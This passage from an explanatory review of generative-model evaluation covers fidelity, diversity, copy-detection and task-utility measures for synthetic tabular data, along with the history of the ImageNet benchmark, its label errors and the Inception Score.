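They then turned known failures into small tests on artificial data, added some tests of their own, and wrote the pass criteria into code. In one test, the generated data follow the same normal distribution as the real data, except that the mean is shifted. As the shift goes from strongly negative to zero to strongly positive, the score should rise and then fall. To pass the purpose criterion, the score's peak must be at least 0.2 higher than its value at either extreme. To pass the limits criterion, the score must be within 0.05 of 1 when the shift is zero and within 0.05 of 0 at both extremes. A measure must meet the criteria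 with 1, 8 and 64 variables.

The table shows how many of these tests each measure passed, with the fidelity measure first and the diversity measure second.

| Pair | Purpose (14 tests) | Limits (13 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Improved precision and recall | 8 and 5 | 2 and 4 |
| Density and coverage | 8 and 5 | 8 and 7 |
| Integrated α-precision and β-recall | 6 and 5 | 3 and 3 |
| Precision cover and recall cover (a ball must contain several records to count) | 4 and 4 | 5 and 8 |
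| Symmetric precision and recall (the lower of two versions of each score) | 5 and 5 | 4 and 3 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall (a probability of being in the region, instead of yes or no) | 9 and 7 | 2 and 2 |

Some tests matter more than others for a given use, so these totals are not a ranking. Some results are also borderline, and seven changed because of different random seeds when other researchers reran the code.

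All twelve measures failed the purpose test when one variable differed among many identical ones, and all failed to distinguish rounded values from continuous ones. None was suitable for judging whether a generator is good in absolute terms. With 64 variables, the best attainable integrated α-precision was about 0.5, a score that would indicate bad data with fewer variables. Density reached about 200 in some tests, although identical distributions score about 1. Every measure also depended on dataset size, and many still did at around 10,000 records.

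The tests also showed that "diversity" is ambiguous. A generator whose output is much too spread out covers all the real data but rarely produces anything typical. Räisä and colleagues accepted either a high or a low diversity score in this case, as long as the measure was consistent.

### Why distances miss these faults

All twelve measures use Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences over all variables. In the test with one faulty variable, that variable is off by six standard deviations, so its real and generated values hardly overlap. The shift adds 36 to the squared distance between a real and a generated record. With 1,000 other variables, the squared distance between two real records already averages about 2,000 and varies by about 90 from pair to pair, so an extra 36 is too small to stand out. α-precision and β-recall came closest to passing, probably because their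 neural network can learn to emphasise the faulty variable. A classifier can do this too, which explains why it was the only method to detect a single shifted variable in the tests by Bischoff and colleagues.

Overlapping regions cause a similar problem. Two tests each use a pair of cubes with sides of length 1 that share 20% of their volume, so precision and recall should both be 0.2. Producing that overlap takes a shift of 0.8 with one variable but only 0.025 along each axis with 64, because every axis reduces the overlap a little. With 64 variables, the centres of the cubes are only 0.2 apart, while two random points in the same cube are typically 3.3 apart. Distance-based measures therefore barely distinguish the cubes.

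Another test places real records on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and generated ones on a smaller or larger sphere with the same centre. With 128 variables, even neighbouring real records are about 1.2 apart. A generated record at radius 0.1 is only about 1.0 from every real record, so it lies inside the balls around real records and precision is wrongly high. At radius 1.9 it is about 2.1 away, and precision is correctly low. Tables with many columns can have the same problem, since a record with average values in every column may be closer to each real record than real records are to each other. A generator that produces such average records can then score high on precision.

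The measures fail to detect a difference in rounding when the rounding is fine compared with the gaps between records. If 1,000 records have values with a standard deviation of 1,000, neighbours near the middle are about 2.5 apart, while rounding to a whole number moves a value by at most 0.5. This failure is less worrying in practice because anyone who knows that a column should contain whole numbers can check for decimals directly.

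### How much the failures matter

Räisä and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that artificial data are too simple to represent real tables. They reply that simple data isolate one fault and have a known right answer, and that a measure that fails on them is unlikely to work on anything harder. This argument is convincing for outliers and lost groups, which are common in real data, but weaker for the more extreme tests. A measure's failure on 1,000 unrelated columns is weak evidence that it will fail on a table with ten, and the columns of real tables are usually related.

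A second objection is that some tests may be irrelevant or badly designed. The paper replies that a critic would have to dismiss many tests before any measure passed, which is fair given the totals above.

The third objection is that an imperfect measure can still be useful. Räisä and colleagues agree, and say that a measure need not pass every test to be used, so their conclusion is more modest than their title. Researchers can use these measures to compare generators if they can show that the known failures do not apply to their data. They can also choose a measure based on the fault they care about. For example, Räisä and colleagues recommend probabilistic precision and recall for detecting lost or invented groups, and advise against improved precision and recall when there are outliers.

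Some researchers still prefer separate scores to a single distance. *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data* (2025) covers data for estimating the effects of medical treatments. It calls precision and recall analysis the most useful way to compare patients' characteristics, because data holders can then choose the balance between realism and diversity. *SynAE* (2026) found this trade-off in generated test tasks for AI agents. When a generator blanked out and refilled more of each original task, the new tasks became more diverse but less faithful.

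### A pair that claims meaningful scores

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, aimed to provide the missing absolute scores. Clipped Density shrinks any real ball larger than the median ball and caps each generated record's contribution at 1. In the blood pressure diagram, the ball around 180 shrinks to between 175 and 185. Only the patient at 113 still counts, so the score before calibration is 0.25, which matches the one plausible record in four. Clipped Coverage counts the generated records in each real ball, up to k, so one record is no longer enough for full credit. Salvy and colleagues calibrate both measures so that replacing a tenth of a perfect sample with bad records lowers the score by 0.1.

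On CIFAR-10, the older density measure gave its best score, 2.47, to a model called RESFLOW. Four unusual real photographs, including one of a camouflaged cat, each had more than 10,000 of the 50,000 generated images in their balls. Clipping reduced RESFLOW's score to 0.00.

However, the new pair still fails on the hardest problems, which are rounding, the cubes, the spheres and the single faulty variable. On the tests by Räisä and colleagues, its two measures passed 9 and 7 of the 14 tests for purpose, the same as probabilistic precision and recall. They passed 8 and 6 of the 13 tests for limits, about the same as density and coverage. Salvy and colleagues dispute some of the other failures, including two where Clipped Coverage scored 0.947 and 0.941 against a pass mark of 0.95.

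These results limit what we can conclude from the absolute scores. The best generators of CIFAR-10 images scored about 0.4, which Salvy and colleagues interpret as equivalent to a mix of 40% good images and 60% bad ones. But the calibration assumes that bad records lie outside every real ball, as images of pure noise do. A patient record with one impossible value among hundreds of normal ones can lie well inside a ball and count as good.

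### Detecting copies

Precision and recall do not penalise copying, so copying needs a separate score. Alaa and colleagues define *authenticity* as the share of generated records that are not copies of training records, where copies may include a little noise. To estimate it, they find the training record closest to each generated record. They count the generated record as a copy if it is closer to that training record than any other training record is.

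This rule is so strict that it would count about two thirds of new real records as copies when there is a single variable, and about half when there are many. A model with an authenticity of 0.4 may therefore score no worse than new real data would.

The more common measure is the *distance to closest record* (DCR), the distance from each generated record to its nearest training record. For tables, it usually combines Euclidean distance for numbers with a count of mismatches for categories. Some papers report the average DCR and treat a larger average as more private. Others pass a dataset if the 5th percentile of its distances to the training data is at least as large as that of held-out real records. A table in which 4% of the rows are exact copies could pass this test if its other rows are far enough from the training data.

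*A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* (2025) measures the distance from each real record to the nearest generated one, then compares the distances for training and held-out records. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that an exact match does not prove memorisation, because two people can have the same values, and that a lack of exact matches does not prove privacy.

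*Membership tests*, which predict whether a record was in the training data, as in Shrivastava's study, address the privacy question more directly. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) compared such tests with DCR on more than 10,000 datasets from nine combinations of generator and table. In seven combinations, every dataset passed the DCR test and two similar ones, yet membership tests reached an AUC above 0.8 for some people in these datasets. Most of this work looked at unusual records, which are often the most exposed. A test of all 1,000 training records in one combination gave an AUC of at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54.

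The same was true of two diffusion models. All 20 datasets passed the DCR test, but membership tests with access to the model's internals often identified more than 20% of the training records without a false alarm. Average DCR did not predict which datasets leaked more, although ten datasets per model are too few to rule out a weak relation.

An example from the Adult census table shows why distances miss such leaks. Only one person in the table has "Holland-Netherlands" as native country. When the training data included this person, 92% of the datasets from the generator CTGAN contained that value, and otherwise none did. Anyone who sees the value in a generated dataset can therefore infer that the person was in the training data. Distances miss this because country is only one of 15 columns and the others outweigh it, as in the test with one faulty variable. The generated rows with this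 value were not the closest to that person's record.

Later work points to further problems with using distance to detect copying. *PRIVET* (2025) reports that a record's distance to the generated data depends mainly on how crowded its surroundings are, and less on whether it was in the training set. *When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that language models used as table generators can repeat strings of digits from training rows, even when the generated row as a whole is far from the training row in Euclidean distance.

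Researchers still use distances because they take little computation. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that releases new data every week from billions of records. Stronger membership tests may require training many extra generators, which would delay each release.

Membership tests have limits too, since a low score may only mean that the test was weak. Byun and colleagues ran 13 tests and reported the highest AUC. For the neural generator TVAE, this score averaged 0.668 with 32 training rows and 0.587 with 128, so the risk was greatest with the smallest training set. Taking the highest of 13 results can also push the score above 0.5 by chance. *CoRTeC* (2026) reports DCR beside four membership tests and adds a useful check by presenting real training rows as generated ones. A test that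 fails to detect these copies can't support a claim of privacy.

A privacy guarantee has to come from how the generator is trained. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, recommend *differential privacy*, which limits how much the output can change when one person's data are added or removed. The limit also holds against attacks nobody has thought of yet. They still advise testing the generated data before release, to see the practical risk more clearly.

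## Can usefulness for a task serve as the measure?

The distances and coverage scores described so far compare generated records with real ones, regardless of how the generated records will be used. Another approach is to use them for a task and score the result. For tables and labelled images, the task is usually to train a predictor.

### Train on synthetic, test on real

The procedure has five steps:

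1. Split the real records into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the generator on the training set and produce new records.
3. Choose a target column, such as the diagnosis, and train a classifier on the generated records to predict it from the other columns.
4. Test this classifier on the real test set.
5. Train the same kind of classifier on the real training set, test it on the same test set, and compare the two scores.

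Researchers call this "train on synthetic, test on real", and papers on tabular data often report the result as "efficacy". *Beyond Realism* (Simionescu and Costa, 2026) cites examples from 2017 on medical time series and from 2018 on images.

Suppose a classifier splits the patients in the earlier table at a pressure of 140 and predicts the more common diagnosis on each side. Trained on the six real patients, it predicts hypertension for patients above 140 and not for the others. Trained on the six generated patients, it predicts the opposite, because most of those below 140 have the diagnosis and most of those above do not. On new real patients who follow the real pattern, the first classifier is always right and the second is always wrong. The reversal is an accident of having only six generated rows. With thousands of rows from the same generator, pressure would be unrelated to the diagnosis,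 and the second classifier would be right about half the time.

The method is attractive because it provides an error rate for generators, which they otherwise lack. Every real patient in the test set has a diagnosis, so each of the classifier's predictions is either right or wrong. The method also doesn't require choosing an embedding or a distance, and step 5 provides a reference point from real data.

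### The target, the predictor and the tuning

Scoring a generator on a single target column tests only how that column depends on the others. In the same table, pressure alone determines the diagnosis, so a generator that shuffled the patients' ages would get a perfect score with diagnosis as the target but do no better than guessing with age as the target.

The ranking of generators also depends on the choice of predictor. Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik (2025), in *TabStruct*, compared 13 table generators using a tuned combination of nine predictors. When they replaced it with an untuned combination of three, CTGAN fell from second place to tenth. Removing one of the nine also changed the order considerably. They suggest that different predictors suit different targets. For example, nearest-neighbour methods tend to do well when there are many classes, and boosted trees when some values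 are much more common than others.

*Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning* contains a similar case. On average over 14 datasets, CTGAN beat its successor CTABGAN+ by 42.8 to 36.5 when the predictor was XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, but lost by 45.6 to 48.3 when the predictor was a small neural network. The results for CTABGAN+ varied widely between runs, so part of this reversal may be noise.

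Researchers could make their scores comparable by agreeing on a target and a set of predictors for each dataset, but the ranking would apply only to that target and those predictors.

### Predicting every column instead of one

Jiang and colleagues wanted to know whether a generator with a good task score had also learned how the other columns relate to each other. They started with data in which these relationships were known, drawing 100,000 rows from each of six published causal models in fields such as insurance, weather and medicine. Each model had been checked by experts and specifies which variables directly influence which others.

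A causal model implies many statements of *conditional independence*. Two variables are conditionally independent if one gives no further information about the other once we know certain other variables. The example in *TabStruct* is a ball whose density and volume determine its mass, which in turn determines the Earth's pull on it. Density and pull are related, but if we already know the mass, the density adds nothing. Jiang and colleagues listed the statements that each model implies, along with matching statements of dependence, and tested them on the generated rows:

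global structure score = statements that hold in the generated rows / all statements tested.

A local version uses only the statements that involve the target.

For most real tables, nobody knows the causal structure, so this score is unavailable. As a substitute, Jiang and colleagues proposed *global utility*, which repeats the train-on-synthetic test with each column as the target. For a column of categories,

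utility of the column = accuracy after training on generated rows / accuracy after training on real rows.

For a numeric column, *TabStruct* calculates utility by dividing the error after training on real rows by the error after training on generated rows. If the typical error in predicting age is 8 years with real rows and 10 with generated ones, the utility is 0.8. Global utility is the average over all columns. Yang and colleagues had already used every column as a target, but *TabStruct* also tests whether the result reflects causal structure.

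The table shows some of the results on the six datasets with known structure. Jiang and colleagues rescaled the scores within each dataset so that the best result is close to 1 and the worst close to 0. A score of 0.92 therefore does not mean 92% of the accuracy of real data.

| Source of the rows | Utility for the one target | Global structure | Global utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training data | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
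| SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| CTGAN | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| TabDiff (diffusion) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| TVAE | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| TabSyn (diffusion) | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

SMOTE and TabDDPM almost swap ranks depending on the column. The benchmark also includes 23 real datasets. Across all 29 datasets, SMOTE had the best single-target utility on 28 but never ranked in the top three on global utility.

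SMOTE's method helps explain this. In classification, it places each new row between two real rows of the same class, so the new row usually has a suitable label. But interpolation can break other relations between columns. For example, one ball might have a density of 1, a volume of 1 and a mass of 1, and another a density of 3, a volume of 3 and a mass of 9. The row halfway between them has a density of 2, a volume of 2 and a mass of 5, but the mass should be 4. TabDDPM instead adds noise to all columns and learns to restore them together. Jiang and colleagues think this is why it and the other diffusion models capture the overall structure well.

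Across the six datasets, global structure had a rank correlation of 0.84 with global utility but only 0.14 with single-target utility. When Jiang and colleagues compared the generators' overall rankings instead of their scores, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.29. On five larger causal models with 109 to 724 variables, they were 0.81 and 0.13. Single-target utility did have a correlation of 0.78 with the local structure around the target.

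The other measures also followed global structure less closely than global utility did. Over all 11 causal models, the correlation was 0.40 for a column-by-column score, 0.46 for β-recall and 0.83 for global utility. A classifier two-sample test reached 0.50 on three of the models, but it used logistic regression, and a stronger classifier might have done better.

Global utility was also less sensitive to the predictors used. Three untuned predictors gave the same order of the 13 generators as nine tuned ones, probably because a predictor's strengths and weaknesses average out over many columns. Using the untuned predictors takes much less computing time, since the full version allowed up to an hour of tuning per column for each of ten data splits. Without dividing by the real-data result, the correlation with global structure fell from 0.84 to 0.57.

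### How far the evidence for global utility goes

Jiang and colleagues stress that they observed the link between global utility and causal structure but did not prove it. They could check it only on data generated from known causal models, because the causal structure of the 23 real datasets was unknown. Generated data may be tidier than real data, but when they added as many as five hidden common causes to three of the models, the correlation stayed between 0.72 and 0.76.

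The ranking of individual generators is less certain. In *How Well Does Your Tabular Generator Learn the Structure of Tabular Data?*, Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik (2025) tested nine generators on seven datasets with known structure, using an earlier version of their benchmark. TabDDPM came second to last on global structure for classification datasets and last for regression datasets, where the target is a number. SMOTE came second for regression. The two versions used different datasets and scored structure differently, so both results may be right, but TabDDPM's move from near the bottom to near the top leaves its rank far from settled.

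The main finding about task scores held in both versions. In the earlier version, the ranking by task performance correlated more strongly with local structure than with global structure, at 0.90 versus 0.57 for classification and 0.77 versus 0.33 for regression.

The team has since evaluated its own generator, *TabFORGE*, against 22 others on 45 datasets, and emphasises the model's strong structural fidelity. This is another case of developers scoring a model on their own measure. But TabEBM, an earlier generator by members of the same team, scored poorly on global structure in *TabStruct* (0.26).

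Global utility also doesn't penalise copying. The real training data scored 0.99, so a generator that returned its training table unchanged would score the same.

### What generated records add to real ones

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 real patients and wants to add generated records to improve a classifier. Copies of the real records would help little, since the classifier is already trained on them. Simionescu and Costa propose a protocol, GUIDE, that tests this use separately.

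GUIDE splits the real data into a first training set, an extra training set and a test set. The generator learns from the first set only and produces as many records as the extra set contains. Researchers then train four classifiers on different data and test them all on the same real records. The scores here are invented for illustration:

| Training data | Score on real test data |
|---|---|
| First real set | 0.80 |
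| Generated records only | 0.76 |
| First real set + generated records | 0.81 |
| First real set + extra real set | 0.84 |

*Quality* is the train-on-synthetic score as a share of the real one:

Quality = generated only / first real set = 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95.

*Utility*, which has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, is the improvement from adding generated records as a share of the improvement from adding equally many real ones:

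Utility = (0.81 − 0.80) / (0.84 − 0.80) = 0.25.

GUIDE limits both scores to the range from 0 to 1. In this example, the generated records are almost as good as real ones when used alone, but they add only a quarter as much as the same number of new patients would.

GUIDE has two further scores that measure resemblance. *Indistinguishability* comes from a classifier two-sample test, rescaled so that 1 means the classifier is guessing. *Similarity* examines each record's nearest neighbours within its class. If a share p of these neighbours are generated, the record scores

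H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 for an even mix of real and generated neighbours and 0 if all are of one kind.

To rank generators, Simionescu and Costa first subtract a margin for uncertainty from each of the four scores and group the generators by how many of the results fall below a set threshold. Within each group, they then repeatedly draw scores from each generator's observed spread and count how often one generator matches or beats another on all four measures and beats it on at least one.

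The margins have a theoretical basis, but Simionescu and Costa used approximate values and a different accuracy score from the one in their proofs, so the screens do not give formal guarantees. The screens' results also depend on the classifier: in controlled experiments, the share of runs that failed the Utility screen ranged from 0% with nearest neighbours to 50% with a simple probabilistic classifier. All 13 molecule generators in one comparison passed the Indistinguishability screen, but only three passed the Utility screen.

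### Copies that resemble real data more and help less

The clearest evidence for separating usefulness from resemblance is a copying experiment. Simionescu and Costa drew the "generated" set from the same artificial distribution as the real sets, so it began as what a perfect generator would produce. They then replaced a growing share of it with exact copies of records from the first training set. Before seeing the results, they predicted that Quality would barely change and Utility would fall.

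In the default set-up, Utility fell steadily as copying increased (rank correlation −1.00). Similarity rose just as steadily, and Indistinguishability almost as steadily (0.97). Quality showed no consistent trend. A researcher who looked only at resemblance would have concluded that the generator was improving. When the team varied the classifier, the fall in Utility was less regular, with an average correlation of −0.43.

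A low Utility score alone doesn't show that a model has copied records, because other faults lower Utility too. When Simionescu and Costa replaced generated records with repeats of one record per class, all four scores fell. They also compared SMOTE with a method that takes the difference between two neighbouring records and adds a multiple of it to a third. This method can produce records outside the gaps between existing ones. On a task with two interlocking spirals, both methods had a perfect Quality of 1.00, but SMOTE's Utility was 0.41 and the other method's was 0.73.

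The conflict also appeared with trained image generators. On CIFAR-10, a small version of StyleGAN2 came third on both FID and KID but had a Utility of 0. A transformer-based model came fourth on both distances and had the highest Quality and Utility.

Utility is hard to measure when extra real data barely help. If 1,000 more real patients raise a classifier's score by only 0.002, an error of 0.001 in the improvement from generated records changes Utility by 0.5. When the improvement from real data is 0.001 or less, GUIDE omits Utility and reports the raw improvement from generated records instead. The text experiment had no matching set of extra real headlines, so Simionescu and Costa could not compute Utility.

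Generated records that can replace real data may still be poor additions to it. In *Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff*, adding 2,500 generated rows to the real training data lowered XGBoost's average score for all six established generators tested on the full 14 datasets. The scores ranged from 73.5 to 76.0, compared with 76.9 for real data alone. CTABGAN+ was the worst of the six as a replacement for real data but the second best as an addition, although second and fifth place were only 0.6 points apart. DiffICL, the generator the paper introduces, scored 77.0, too close to 76.9 to show a clear benefit.

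### Whether task scores should overrule distances

*Breaking the Quality-Privacy Tradeoff in Tabular Data Generation via In-Context Learning* argues that task performance should be the main measure of quality. The researchers ran each generator five times on each of 14 datasets, which had between 259 and 10,535 training rows. They scored every generated table with four predictors and four measures of resemblance: a column-by-column score, a score for pairs of columns, α-precision and β-recall. After the researchers put scores from different datasets on a common scale, the four predictors agreed closely. The resemblance measures all had correlations below 0.6 with task performance, the lowest being 0.48 for the column-by-column score. The researchers concluded that these measures do not reflect how useful generated data is in practice.

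This is good evidence that resemblance scores are a poor substitute for testing the task. A hospital that wants to train a classifier on generated patient records should choose a generator by training a classifier on each generator's output and testing it on real records, rather than by picking the generator with the best α-precision.

The evidence that task performance measures quality in general is weaker. The paper assumes that generated tables are mainly meant to replace real data in prediction, and then judges the other measures by how well they agree with predictors. A low correlation shows that two measures differ, but not which one is right. The agreement among the four predictors doesn't show that they are right either, because all four had the same target column. If a generator lost a relation that did not involve the target, all four could miss it, as single-target utility did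 in *TabStruct*.

### Uses that nobody tested

Jiang and colleagues argue that a task score cannot serve as a general measure, and give the example of Mixup, which blends pairs of photographs to make extra training images. The blends often improve a classifier, but most look nothing like real photographs, so they would be useless to someone who wanted realistic pictures.

The same problem arises with tables. A hospital that chose a generator by single-target utility would have picked SMOTE on almost every dataset in *TabStruct*. But SMOTE's rows were also closer to the training records than any other generator's, and in Shrivastava's study an attacker could often tell which patients had been in SMOTE's training data. So a hospital that wanted to publish the table would have chosen poorly by relying on the task score.

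The objection matters less when the data has a single, known use. If a hospital keeps its generated patient records to itself and uses them only to train a classifier for hypertension, it does not need the link between age and income to be right. A more realistic table would serve the hospital less well if it trained a worse classifier.

Outside researchers, however, may ask questions that the hospital did not anticipate. Global utility covers more of these than a single target does, but it only measures how well each column can be predicted from the others. Suppose a generator produces twice as many 70-year-olds as it should, but gives patients of each age realistic blood pressures and diagnoses. Predictors trained on its rows could still do well on real patients, so global utility could stay high. But anyone who used the table to estimate how many 70-year-olds the hospital treats would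 get about twice the true number.

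## What did shared tests do for image research?

Image researchers have twice settled on a shared test. From 2010 they used one for naming the object in a photograph, and from about 2017 they used another for generating new images. Only the first test had accepted answers, one for each image.

### How the ImageNet challenge worked

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. By August 2014 it held 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories. The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how they turned part of ImageNet into an annual competition. The challenge used 1,000 categories, including 120 breeds of dog from 2012 onwards. It had about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and, in most years, 100,000 test images. An earlier competition,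 PASCAL VOC, had only 20 categories and about 20,000 images in 2010.

The organisers released the test images but withheld their labels. Teams trained their programs on the labelled training images, sent their predictions for the test images to a server, and learned the results when the competition closed. Every team therefore had the same data, task, measure and rules, which made the challenge a full benchmark.

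Each image had one label, even if it showed several objects. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and a program could not know which of the two to name. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses:

top-5 error = (test images whose label is not among the five guesses) / (all test images).

In the first years the organisers computed two other errors besides the top-5 error. One allowed a single guess, and the other penalised mistaking a dog for a container ship more than mistaking one dog breed for another. All three ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 error. The choice of measure mattered far less here than in Shrivastava's comparison of table generators, where it changed the winner.

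### The result of 2012

The table shows the winning top-5 error by year. The figures up to 2012 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

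Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. It was a convolutional neural network with 60 million parameters that learned visual features from the pixels, while its rivals mostly relied on features that engineers had designed. AlexNet had an error of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up and 27.0% and 27.1% for the next two teams. Its lead of 9.8 points amounted to 9,800 of the 100,000 test images, and chance would explain a few tenths of a point at most. The Toronto team also reached 15.3% by using extra training images, so 16.4% is the fair figure to compare with the others.

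AlexNet's lead could not have come from easier data or a convenient choice of measure, because its rivals had the same training images and nobody had seen the test labels. The older methods had improved by only 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011. Most of the 24 teams in the 2013 challenge used convolutional networks, as did almost all of the 36 teams in 2014.

*Academic competitions* (2023) argues that the challenge was the catalyst and test bed for the rise of these methods, though it did not itself produce them. The effect of the shared test is hard to separate from that of the data, because ImageNet also gave researchers far more labelled photographs to train on than they had before. But the shared test showed everyone in the field, on the same day, how large the difference was, which the data alone would not have done.

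The organisers retired the classification task after 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* puts a trained human's error at about 5%, and by then the winning error was less than half that.

### One accepted label for each image

All of this depended on each image having one accepted label, which made errors easy to define and count. To get the labels, the organisers searched the web for images of each category and asked online workers whether each image contained it. They kept an image only if a convincing majority said yes, and required more votes for difficult categories such as Burmese cats than for cats in general. When they later checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors, or 0.3%.

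Other researchers have since found many more errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. An earlier analysis, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), cites an estimate of about 20%. Some of these errors would escape a quick check. One snake was labelled as a Saharan horned viper, but Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and identified the snake as a sidewinder, a nearly identical American species. They also revised some category definitions, so they probably counted as errors some labels that the organisers would have accepted.

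Many images also have more than one valid label. The share depends on who is counting:

- around 16% in one set of reassessed labels, according to *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024);
- roughly 20% and 40–60% in two earlier studies that *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites;
- 33.3% according to Volkov and colleagues, who also found that 3.8% of the images show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

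Volkov and colleagues explain why such counts vary. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the result depended on how far each annotator zoomed in, so they switched to objects that a person notices immediately. Even so, a photograph that ImageNet labels "computer mouse" now has eight labels, including a keyboard, a desk and a T-shirt.

The original label often came from the search query that had found the image and might not name the most prominent object, so it was partly a convention. The competition could still work because every team accepted the labels and the organisers scored every program against the same ones.

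### A second test set

By the late 2010s, researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the same ImageNet images for years. Most papers used the validation set, whose labels were public. Models could therefore have improved on those images without getting better at recognising objects in general.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They followed the original process as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving workers the same instructions. They then ran existing models on the new set, from methods that preceded AlexNet to the best models of 2018.

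Every model did worse on the new test set, with accuracy on a single guess falling by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. With five guesses, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on both sets, and ResNet-152, a version of the 2015 winner, was 21st on both. The first-placed model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, but only 0.4 points had separated them on the original set.

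Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

drop = effect of tuning to the old images + effect of different images + chance.

Chance could explain about one point in a set of this size. To separate the other two, they compared older and newer models. Newer models had benefited from more years of tuning on the old images, so if tuning were the cause, they should have lost more. They lost slightly less. The relation was close to a straight line:

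new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scored 10 points higher than another on the old images scored about 11 points higher on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were simply a little harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, the models' accuracies were almost the same as on the old images.

The labels may also have contributed to the drop. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* estimates that about 48% of the new images have more than one valid label, compared with about 16% of the old ones. If an image labelled "strawberry" also shows an apple, a model whose only guess is "apple" is marked wrong, and this happens more often if more images show several objects. But the two percentages come from different relabelling projects, so part of the gap may be due to differences in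 how the annotators worked.

### Why rankings carried over better than scores

The straight line shows why a ranking can survive when the scores do not. Suppose a new test changes every model's accuracy according to

new = a × old + b.

If every model that scores x on one test scores ax + b on another, the models keep the same order whenever a is positive, but they keep the same scores only if a = 1 and b = 0. Harder photographs or noisier labels affect all models, so they change a and b but need not change the order.

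The test by Recht and colleagues was mild because it kept the same categories and image source. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but as different from it as possible. They took the main network designs developed for ImageNet over the years and trained each from scratch on the new data. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier designs by a similar amount. Salaudeen and Hardt note, however, that absolute accuracies typically drop sharply after even small changes to a dataset.

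*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* offers one reason for such drops. Shirali and Hardt rebuilt ImageNet by searching the captions of LAION, a huge collection of web images, and models trained on ImageNet did much worse on the new version. ImageNet's makers had selected images by showing them to workers, and Shirali and Hardt argue that this favoured stereotypical and overly simple pictures. Choosing images by caption alone reduces that bias.

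*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which examines what can be inferred from a benchmark score, draws the same distinction. A model's error rate on ImageNet is a poor guide to its error rate on other photographs, but models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image benchmarks. ImageNet scores are therefore enough to track engineering progress, but not to predict how often a program will fail in use. The same limit weakens claims that a program has beaten humans, since those claims compare scores.

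Label errors have mostly had little effect on rankings too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average across ten test sets, but found that correcting or removing them left the relative rankings unchanged. The errors matter more as models become about as accurate as the labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced a corrected set of labels and found that accuracy on the original labels closely tracked accuracy on the corrected ones among the weaker half of its models, but less closely among the stronger half. Several models agreed with the corrected labels more often than the original labels did, so a disagreement with the original label was no longer good evidence that the model was wrong.

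A flaw can also change rankings if it affects one kind of model more than another. With the new labels of Volkov and colleagues, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for models trained on ImageNet's own labels, but by 5–6% for multimodal language models, which learn from images and text of many kinds. A single line relating old scores to new ones therefore no longer fits both groups. The old labels had understated the accuracy of the multimodal models, so one that trailed slightly on the old labels could lead on the new ones.

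### The Inception Score

A generated photograph has no label to check, so researchers evaluated such images with Inception-V3, a network trained on ImageNet's labels. Inception-V3 is a successor of GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet competition.

The Inception Score, which dates from 2016, uses the network's guesses about what each generated image shows. If p(y|x) is the probability the network gives to category y for image x, and p(y) is the average of these probabilities over all generated images, the score is

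IS = exp[average of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)) over the generated images].

A higher score is better. The score is high if the network assigns a high probability to one category for each image and the images together cover many categories. It ranges from 1 to 1,000, the number of categories.

The formula does not use real images, so a generator that returned one clear picture per category, over and over, could score close to 1,000. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of up to 399 for versions of a single generator, far better than the 232 it reports for the real photographs in ImageNet's validation set.

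### The Fréchet Inception Distance

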